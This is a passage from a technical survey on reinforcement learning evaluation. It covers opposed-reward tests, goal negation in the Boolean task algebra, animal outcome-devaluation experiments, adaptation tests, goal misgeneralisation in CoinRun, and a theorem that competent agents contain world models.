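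In a simple case, the reward is minus the distance to a target on a line. An agent that receives −3, takes one step and then receives −2 can infer that it moved the right way and has two steps left. The method needs a reward that changes almost everywhere, and it becomes harder as the state gains dimensions. Byrd and colleagues tested policies that had to move a point towards a target. Policies given only rewards reached 99 per cent of the optimal reward in one dimension but 57 per cent in six, while policies given the state stayed at about 99 per cent throughout. On three more complex tasks, the reward-only policies performed between 66 and 95 per cent as well as policies given the state.

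The transfer tests that Byrd and colleagues call zero-shot keep the reward and change what the agent would see. A policy trained on a flat, top-down racing game also drove in a 3D version because it never used the picture. An opposed-reward test instead keeps the observations and changes the reward.

Such a policy's response to a reversed reward would depend on how it has learned to use the reward values. If it keeps going when the reward rises and turns when it falls, it would correctly move away from the target under the negated reward. If it uses the reward to estimate its distance, it would fail, because it would receive +3 where it had only ever seen −3. Byrd and colleagues trained their policies partly by imitating an expert that could see the observations, which could encourage either habit.

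If a frozen policy's actions depend on the rewards it receives, its score under exact negation need not be minus its original score, as it would be for other frozen policies. A pass would show that the policy can adapt within an episode, because it has to discover the new aim by acting under it, whereas the other agents receive the new reward function before the episode starts.

The clamped backward reward for the cheetah would be a particularly bad match for these agents, because a cheetah running forward would receive zero reward at every step and have no signal to slow down or reverse.

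## Negating a goal by logic

*A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2020) proves that an agent can negate its goal with simple arithmetic and get the best policy in tasks where it has to finish at the right place. If the agent has learned the right kind of value function, it can turn "reach A" into "reach any goal but A" without further experience or planning.

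### Tasks that differ only in their goals

All tasks in the algebra share the same states, actions and deterministic transitions. An episode ends when the agent reaches a goal state. The reward for reaching a goal may differ between tasks, but all other rewards, such as −0.1 for each move, must be the same. Returns are undiscounted.

Two special tasks set the limits. The universal task, U, pays the highest available reward at every goal, and the empty task, ∅, pays the lowest. The negation of a task M has the reward:

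r_¬M = r_U + r_∅ − r_M

If every goal gives a reward of either 2 or −0.1, this formula swaps the two. Away from the goals, rewards are the same in every task, so a move with a reward of −0.1 in M has the same reward in its negation. The negation is therefore a semantic opposite of M. Exact negation would give the agent a reward of 0.1 for every such move, so the agent could accumulate an unlimited return by never finishing.

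The algebra also has OR, which takes the larger of two tasks' rewards, and AND, which takes the smaller. The usual laws of logic hold only if goals have just two possible rewards, but the proof for negation doesn't require that restriction.

### A value for every goal

An ordinary value function gives the return from the best available goal and no information about the others. Nangue Tasse and colleagues replace it with an extended value function, Q̄(s, g, a), which has a separate value for each goal g. It gives the return from taking action a in state s and then doing as well as possible while aiming to finish at g. If the agent finishes at any other goal, it receives a large penalty instead of the task's reward:

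penalty ≤ min{r_MIN, (r_MIN − r_MAX) × D}

Here r_MIN and r_MAX are the lowest and highest rewards, and D is the greatest number of steps that the quickest route between two states can take. To choose an action, the agent first takes the maximum of Q̄ over all goals, which gives the ordinary Q*. The values for the negated task are:

Q̄_¬M = Q̄_U + Q̄_∅ − Q̄_M

The proof has four steps:

1. The penalty outweighs anything the agent could gain by finishing elsewhere. The best policy for aim g therefore finishes at g if it can, however little g pays.
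2. Tasks differ only in what they pay at the end, so the best route to g is the same in every task.
3. The value of aiming for g is therefore G + r_M(g), where G is the total reward along the route and does not depend on the task.
4. Substituting this into the formula gives (G + r_U) + (G + r_∅) − (G + r_M(g)) = G + r_¬M(g), which is the correct value for the negated task.

Negating a goal by logic works where picking the action with the lowest Q* does not, because the policy for each goal stays the same and the agent chooses among goals only after the negation. Nangue Tasse and colleagues point out that this amounts to generalised policy improvement with one policy for each goal. The penalty forces the agent to learn a policy for reaching B even when only A is rewarded.

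### A grid with four goals

As an example, an agent moves on a five-by-five grid without walls. The goals are at the corners: A at the bottom left, B at the bottom right, C at the top left and D at the top right. The agent starts one square to the right of A, and each move gives a reward of −0.1. The agent ends the episode by stopping at a corner, which gives a reward of 2 if that corner satisfies the task and −0.1 otherwise.

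| Aim | Moves | Universal task | Empty task | Reach A | Not A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.9 | −0.2 | 1.9 | −0.2 |
| B | 3 | 1.7 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 1.7 |
| C | 5 | 1.5 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 1.5 |
| D | 7 | 1.3 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 1.3 |

The last column is the universal value plus the empty value, minus the value for "reach A". For B, this is 1.7 − 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.7. B has the highest value in the column, so the agent moves three squares right and stops.

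With ordinary values, the same formula gives −0.2 for moving left and −0.4 for moving right, so the agent walks to A, the wrong goal, and stops there. A is the nearest goal in the universal and empty tasks as well as in "reach A", so none of the three ordinary values contains the return from finishing at B.

### The experiments on negation

Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested the method in Four Rooms, a grid of connected rooms with a goal in the centre of each. The agent learned two tasks, reaching either of the top rooms and reaching either of the left rooms. NOT, AND and OR can combine these into 16 tasks, one for every possible set of desired goals, and ten of them require NOT. One of the ten is "neither top nor left", for which the agent must go to the bottom-right room, although neither training task rewarded going there.

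The researchers tested the combined policies on the 16 tasks over 100,000 episodes from random starting positions and found them optimal. They then relaxed the assumptions by adding rewards for being near goals, letting tasks end in different places, and making the agent sometimes slip in the wrong direction. Most of the policies remained optimal or very close to it.

They also used a video game in which the agent sees 84-by-84-pixel images and collects objects of two shapes and three colours. After learning to collect blue objects and to collect squares, the agent could collect an object that was blue or square but not both, without further learning. The average returns over 1,000 episodes appear only in a chart.

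### What the first task contributes

Every number in the last two columns of the grid's table also appears in the same row under the universal or the empty task. *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof, 2026) proves that this is true of every task in a deterministic environment with two possible end rewards. A task's values for its wanted goals are those of the universal task, and its values for the other goals are those of the empty task. To negate a task, the agent only has to replace the list of wanted goals with the list of unwanted ones.

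The agent therefore never needs to learn "reach A" as a separate task. In the original method, the number of base tasks the agent learns grows with the logarithm of the number of goals. By its formula, 40 goals require six base tasks, although a caption in the paper gives seven. In the newer method, the agent learns two value functions however many goals there are. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof found that learning more base tasks did not improve final performance. Nangue Tasse had already observed in *Towards Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Through Temporal Logics and Zero-Shot Composition* (2024) that two functions are enough.

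*World Value Functions* (Nangue Tasse, Rosman and James, 2022) proves that in deterministic environments even one learned value function is enough, if the agent knows the reward for ending at each goal. The agent subtracts the old end reward from each value and adds the new one. In the grid, the value of aiming for B during "reach A" is −0.4. Subtracting the end reward of −0.1 leaves −0.3 for the route, and adding the new end reward of 2 gives 1.7.

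This makes zero-shot negation weaker evidence of what an agent can learn from one reward. "Reach A" only identifies the goal that "not A" leaves out. The agent can reach B because it has practised reaching B. At the start of each episode in the 2022 algorithm, the agent picks one of the goals it has already found and tries to reach it, even if reaching that goal isn't part of the current task. An agent that had only walked to A would have no accurate value for B, and the formula could not supply one.

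Nangue Tasse, Rosman and James show that if every state is a goal, accurate values for all the goals determine the environment's dynamics. Each action changes the agent's distance to every goal, and together these changes identify the next state. In their Four Rooms experiment, errors in the learned values produced some wrong predictions, but the method still worked when they considered only neighbouring states.

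### When actions have random results

If actions can have random results, the best action may depend on the whole set of acceptable goals. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof demonstrate this with an environment that has a single decision. Each set of goals has its own action, which takes the agent to a random member of the set. An action for a set of k goals costs 0.5/k², and finishing at a wanted goal pays 1. With four goals and the task "not A", some of the options are:

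| Action | Chance of finishing at a wanted goal | Cost | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to B | 100% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Go to B or C at random | 100% | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| Go to B, C or D at random | 100% | 0.056 | 0.944 |
| Go to any of the four at random | 75% | 0.031 | 0.719 |

The third action is the best, because the agent has no reason to give up reward to be certain which of the three goals it reaches. But an extended value function evaluates actions for one goal at a time. When that goal is B, the penalty for finishing at C or D gives the random actions very low values, so the agent gives up 0.5 in reward to go straight to B. The same happens for the other goals, and the combined policy earns 0.5 instead of 0.944.

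Four goals form 15 non-empty sets, and each set needs a different action. With n goals there are 2ⁿ − 1 sets, so no method that combines the values of a small number of policies can be optimal in every random environment.

Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof also measured the effect of slipping in a grid of 16 rooms with one goal each. Without slipping, the original formulas and the list of wanted goals gave nearly the same returns. When half of all moves slipped, the list gave higher returns, and its advantage grew with the share of negated terms in the task's logical expression. The average advantage was 0.200 when at most about a fifth of the terms were negated and 2.343 when more than about four fifths were. These two groups had only five and seven observations, but the advantage also rose steadily across the three larger groups between them, from 0.509 to 1.343.

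The researchers suspect that errors build up because the negation formula combines three learned functions. A bound in Nangue Tasse's thesis supports this. If every learned value is wrong by at most ε, a negated value can be wrong by up to 3ε, whereas AND and OR keep the error within ε.

### "Not A" and "away from A"

In the four-goal grid, an agent given the task "not A" goes to B, which is four moves from A. D is eight moves from A, but B, C and D all give the same reward, so the agent chooses the nearest. Getting as far from A as possible requires ranking the goals, and two end rewards aren't enough to do that.

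Negating a task with graded end rewards can send the agent to the corner farthest from the original goal. Suppose a task called "near A" gives a reward of 2 at A, 1 at B and C, and 0 at D. With a maximum reward of 2 and a minimum of 0, its negation gives 0 at A, 1 at B and C, and 2 at D. From one starting square, the values under the negated task are −0.1 for A, 0.7 for B, 0.5 for C and 1.3 for D, so the agent goes to D, the far corner.

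Nangue Tasse illustrates the difference with a simulated robot arm that moves ten red and ten blue objects into and out of a bin. When the end reward increases with the number of red objects in the bin, negating "pack all the red objects" means taking all of them out. When the reward is all or nothing, it means only not packing all of them, so the robot can stop with nine of the ten in the bin.

The negation of a goal also depends on the choice of limits. With one pair, the negation of "pack or unpack all the red objects" is to pack exactly half of them, and with another, it is to pack or unpack all the blue objects.

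The theorem does not cover the opposed rewards in the main experiments. It allows tasks to differ only in their end rewards, but a cheetah earns reward at every step for running backward. "Not A" also does not restrict the route. If A lies in a corridor between the agent and B, the agent can walk over A, because only stopping there counts. In a task that rewards distance from A at every step, the same route would lower the agent's return.

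### Agents that accept only a target

A goal-conditioned agent takes a target state, A, as input and tries to reach it. The experimenter can enter A, but there may be no input that means "away from A". An agent with forward-backward representations is more flexible because the experimenter can reverse the task vector for A.

One solution is to set a distant state as the target, such as D in the grid. However, the experimenter then has to work out which state is farthest from A, which should be part of the agent's task. For a swimmer in open water, there is no farthest state. A target also can't specify the route, so the agent may pass through A on its way to D. For the cheetah, the target state could include a backward speed of 5 metres per second, but the agent would only have to reach that speed for an instant, not keep running.

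An experimenter with access to the agent's values has more options. For "not A", the agent can pursue the target with the highest value other than A. For "away from A", the agent can add a graded end reward to the penalty for each route and pursue the target with the highest total, as in the grid. World value functions support both calculations.

Reversing the agent's value for A would repeat the mistake of picking the action with the lowest Q*. An agent in a dead end five moves from A would stay there, even if it had learned a perfect route to a room 12 moves from A, because every move out of the dead end brings it closer to A.

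## Interpreting a pass or a failure

Suppose a cheetah trained to run forward is tested on running backward. Concluding from a failure that it learned only how to earn its reward, or from a success that it understands how its body moves, requires premises that the score alone can't establish.

### "It failed, so it learned only its objective"

Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The agent scored far below a specialist on the opposed reward.
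2. With an accurate dynamics model, its planner would have found a good backward gait.
3. The planner had a correct version of the new reward.
4. The dynamics model is therefore wrong about movements that running backward requires.
5. It is wrong because the primary reward determined what the agent learned.
6. The agent therefore learned only how to earn the primary reward.

An agent may fail the opposed task because its planner is too weak to find the gait, or because the task is harder than the primary one. A good specialist doesn't rule out either explanation, because it can improve its policy over thousands of episodes, while a planner such as iCEM has to find each action in a short search. Running the same planner with the true dynamics is a better check. The planner may also have the wrong reward, but only if the agent learns a reward predictor.

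Even if a poor model caused the failure, the primary reward may not be what made the model poor. The network may be too small, or the agent may have had too little experience of any kind. Missing data supports the argument if the agent recorded no backward strides because it kept running forward. But an agent that moves at random also collects few useful strides, and it has no objective that could have narrowed its learning.

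The last inference is too strong in any case. An agent that can't run backward may still predict braking, falling and landing accurately, so justifying the word "only" requires tests on several other tasks.

Comparing two agents rules out some alternative explanations. H-UCRL and OPAX used the same planner, type of model and reward formula, so none of these explains why OPAX did much better on the opposed tasks.

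*What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) traces a robot-arm system's failures on unseen tasks mainly to its video predictions. The system predicts a video of the task and then infers the actions that would produce it. On unseen tasks from the LIBERO collection, the part that infers actions succeeded 57.0 per cent of the time with recorded videos, but 0.4 per cent with videos from the world model Cosmos. A low score for the whole system could not have shown which part was the main problem.

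### "It passed, so it understands the dynamics"

This argument also has a chain of premises:

1. The agent scored close to a specialist on the opposed reward.
2. Only the intended behaviour earns such a score.
3. The agent could produce that behaviour only if it had learned how its body moves in that direction.
4. A model that is accurate for running forward and backward is accurate for other movements too.
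5. The agent therefore understands the dynamics of its environment.

Some opposites are too easy, such as keeping away from a target that a motionless arm doesn't touch anyway.

A symmetric body can also make the test easy. Suppose a cart on a flat track changes speed by 0.1 times its throttle in either direction. A linear model fitted only to forward driving will predict reverse driving perfectly, because the same straight line continues below zero, and the agent will pass without ever having reversed. The model does generalise, but only because the physics matches its linear form. If the wheels dragged in reverse, it would predict the wrong speed. A pass is better evidence when the body is asymmetric, like the cheetah's.

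A model may be accurate for the training task and its opposite but for nothing else. If its dataset has plenty of forward and backward running but no somersaults, the model could support both running tasks and still be useless for flipping. A pass on running backward shows that the model and planner together were good enough for that task from the starting states the experimenter used, but any broader conclusion requires testing more tasks.

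### Outcome devaluation in animals

Psychologists have faced a similar problem with rats. A hungry rat trained to press a lever for food may press it to get the food, or out of habit because the lever is there. The two look the same during training. To tell them apart, psychologists make the food unpleasant without changing the lever, a procedure called outcome devaluation.

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them a second food that did not depend on pressing. They then made one group averse to the lever's food and the other averse to the second food. In the final test, when the lever delivered nothing, the rats averse to the lever's food pressed less than the other group.

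Withholding the food prevents the rats from learning by trial and error that pressing has become unpleasant. They have to combine their existing knowledge that pressing brings this food with their new dislike of it. An animal that stops working for the food under these conditions is guided by the outcome rather than by habit. Barring new experience in a zero-shot test serves the same purpose. The second group of rats shows that the drop in pressing isn't a general effect of acquiring an aversion.

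*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* represents devaluation as a change in the food's reward from +1 to −1, so devaluation is a small opposed-reward test. It also describes the well-known finding that rats respond to devaluation after moderate training but keep pressing the lever after extensive training. The same animal could therefore pass early in training and fail later, which is another reason to test an agent at several points in training.

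A failure is as hard to interpret in rats as in agents. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence for a sugar solution. Some rats received an illness-inducing injection immediately after the session, and others received it six hours later. The next day, the immediate group performed less of the second action than the delayed group, but just as much of the first. In another experiment, all the rats received the injection immediately, then half tasted the sugar again before the test and half tasted only water. The rats that tasted the sugar again performed less of the first action than the others. The rats that tasted only water may have known that the first action led to the sugar without having learned that they now disliked it.

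Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, found a similar problem in research on people. In earlier studies, participants pressed keys for snacks, then ate one of the snacks until they should no longer have wanted it. Many kept pressing for that snack, and some researchers concluded that they were acting from habit. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues used money instead and turned one outcome into a loss. Far fewer of their 107 participants kept pressing for that outcome, and those who did were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. An agent with a faulty reward predictor can fail for much the same reason, because its planner optimizes the wrong reward even though its model of the environment may be accurate.

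The parallel with devaluation is limited because a rat passes by pressing the lever less, whereas a cheetah has to produce a whole new gait to run backward. Running backward therefore tests what the agent is able to do as well as what its actions depend on.

### Adapting to a local change in reward

van Seijen and colleagues based their Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test on neuroscience experiments of this kind. The better of two goals loses most of its value, and the agent first experiences the change only near that goal.

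The gridworld experiments show that an agent with a model and a weak planner can look like an agent with no model. An agent that learned a table of the dynamics and replanned across all states had zero regret, even at a tenth of the usual learning rate. Another agent learned its model the same way but updated only the value of its current state, and it had a regret of 1,720 training steps. Its regret rose to 15,670 when irrelevant features multiplied the number of states by ten. The model-free method Sarsa had a regret of 14,920 without those features.

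Scores can also mislead because an agent that has not adapted may outscore one that has changed its behaviour. Wan and colleagues compared three model-based agents in a similar grid. All three learned the first task about equally well, but only one switched to the other goal after the change. The other two mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing. They scored even lower than Sarsa, which had not adapted and kept going to the old goal for its reduced reward of 1.

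MuZero, PlaNet and DreamerV2 all did poorly on LoCA tests, which suggested a general weakness in neural world models. Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, explain that a model needs to be accurate only along the current policy's path to do well on a single task. After a reward change, the best path may go somewhere else. They also found that part of the problem was how the agents stored experience. An agent with a full memory ordinarily deletes its oldest data, but their version deletes the oldest data near each new observation, so outdated rewards disappear while data from distant places remains. This substantially improved adaptation in PlaNet and DreamerV2.

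*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) concludes from the LoCA results that having a model and searching in it does not establish that an agent can revise outdated predictions while keeping those that are still valid. An opposed-reward test measures a different ability, so an agent could easily pass it and fail LoCA, or the reverse. In LoCA, training episodes on the first task start throughout the state space, so the agent has broad data but must discover the new reward. In an opposed-reward test, the experimenter supplies the new reward, but the agent may lack the data to pursue it.

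### Moving the coin

Goal misgeneralisation is the reverse case, in which the reward stays the same and the environment changes. The agent remains competent but pursues something other than its training reward. Koch, Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) using CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and is rewarded for reaching a coin. They trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the far right. When they then placed the coin at random, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

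Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place in 2, 3, 6 or 11 per cent of levels. Agents trained with a higher percentage of these levels ran past the coin less often in the test.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the basic experiment and measured how often each agent got the coin on 50,000 test levels:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
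|---|---|
| Simple rule: always go right, sometimes jumping | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| Agent trained further on a reward for the coin, which the system inferred and a person selected | 71.70% |

The trained agent's 59.13 per cent is weaker evidence of partial success than it would be on its own, because the simple rule does nearly as well. The coin is often on the way. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the difference of 3.63 points to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and other obstacles. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

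Reversing the reward could not have revealed this. Suppose that one frozen policy seeks the coin and another seeks the right-hand end, and that each succeeds in 90 per cent of training levels. The scores below are invented:

| Policy | Training levels | Training levels, reward negated | Coin moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks the coin | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0.9 |
| Seeks the right-hand end | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0.6 |

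Moving the coin changes what the two policies see, so they act differently. Negating the reward only changes the sign of a frozen policy's score. If the reward were negated after the coin was moved, the two policies' scores would also differ, but only because the coin had moved.

Brown and Young (2026) used this approach on a larger scale in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes, then gave each agent 276 different pairs of objects to choose between. For about 90 per cent of the held-out pairs, a single score per object correctly predicted which one an agent would reach more often. Frozen policies can therefore have fairly consistent preferences, even between objects they never trained on.

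### How many goals would be enough?

Changing the environment helps to identify an agent's goal, and changing the goal helps to identify what the agent has learned about its environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent competent at enough goals must have learned a world model, even if nobody built one into it. Their theorem assumes the following:

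- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its dynamics never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent observes the full state, takes the goal as an input and acts deterministically.
- Goals can be sequences of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences, with n greater than 1.
- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible.

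The agent's choices then determine an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.68 when n = 2, which is almost useless. It falls to 0.07 when n = 101 and 0.02 when n = 1,001.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose pushing a door opens it with an unknown probability. The agent must push the door 100 times, and it chooses in advance between two goals: the door opens at most k times, or it opens more than k times. If the true probability is 0.3, a perfect agent chooses "more than k" for small values of k and switches to "at most k" when k reaches 30. An observer can infer the probability from the value of k at which the agent switches, so the policy must contain that information.

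Some of the assumptions can be relaxed. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act randomly, with δ below one half, and to agents that don't observe the full state. Richens and colleagues note that their proof uses only a small subset of the goals. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, they also recovered fairly accurate models from agents that failed completely at some goals but did well on average.

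Success on one opposed task is still far from showing that an agent has a full model of its environment. For example, an agent might move along a corridor where each attempted step succeeds with probability p and otherwise leaves it in place. The best policy is always to go right to reach the right-hand end and always to go left to reach the left-hand end, whether p is 0.1 or 0.9. The agent can therefore perform perfectly on both tasks while its policy contains no information about p, which it would need to choose between bets like those in the door example.

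The cheetah test doesn't satisfy the other assumptions either. Positions and torques are continuous, and a reward for speed is not a sequence of subgoals. The agents in Plan2Explore, OPAX and COMBRL clearly have dynamics models, and the open question is how accurate those models are.

Richens and colleagues point out that an agent may have a world model and still fail because of planning errors, so the theorem does not imply that an agent without this competence lacks one. The theorem also does not show that a competent agent uses its model to plan. They add that adapting to new environments requires more causal knowledge than adapting to new goals, so an agent could succeed at every goal in one environment and fail when the physics changes.

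### What each pattern of results supports

| Pattern of results | Warranted conclusion |
|---|---|
| A frozen policy scores badly on the negated reward | Nothing new, because its original score already determines this one |
| The agent fails the opposed task, and also fails the primary task when the experimenter supplies that reward as if it were new | The planner, reward predictor, model or code has a general fault |
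| The agent fails the opposed task, and so does its planner with the true dynamics | The planner is too weak for this task, so the result says little about the model |
| A task-trained agent fails, but an explorer with the same kind of model, planner and reward formula passes | The task-trained agent's data did not prepare its model for the opposed task |
| A task-trained agent fails the opposed task and unrelated new tasks about equally | It transfers poorly in general, with no sign that opposition makes the problem worse |
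| A task-trained agent fails the opposed task but passes unrelated tasks of similar difficulty | Something about the reversal is a particular problem |
| The agent passes, but doing nothing scores almost as well | Very little, because the opposed reward is too easy to earn |
| The agent passes the opposed task but fails other new tasks | Its model and planner are good enough for two directions, but not for the environment as a whole |
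| The agent passes many varied tasks, and its model also predicts unfamiliar actions accurately | The model is broadly accurate in this environment, though perhaps not under different physics |
| A frozen policy stays competent but ignores its old target after the target moves | It was pursuing something that merely coincided with the target in training |
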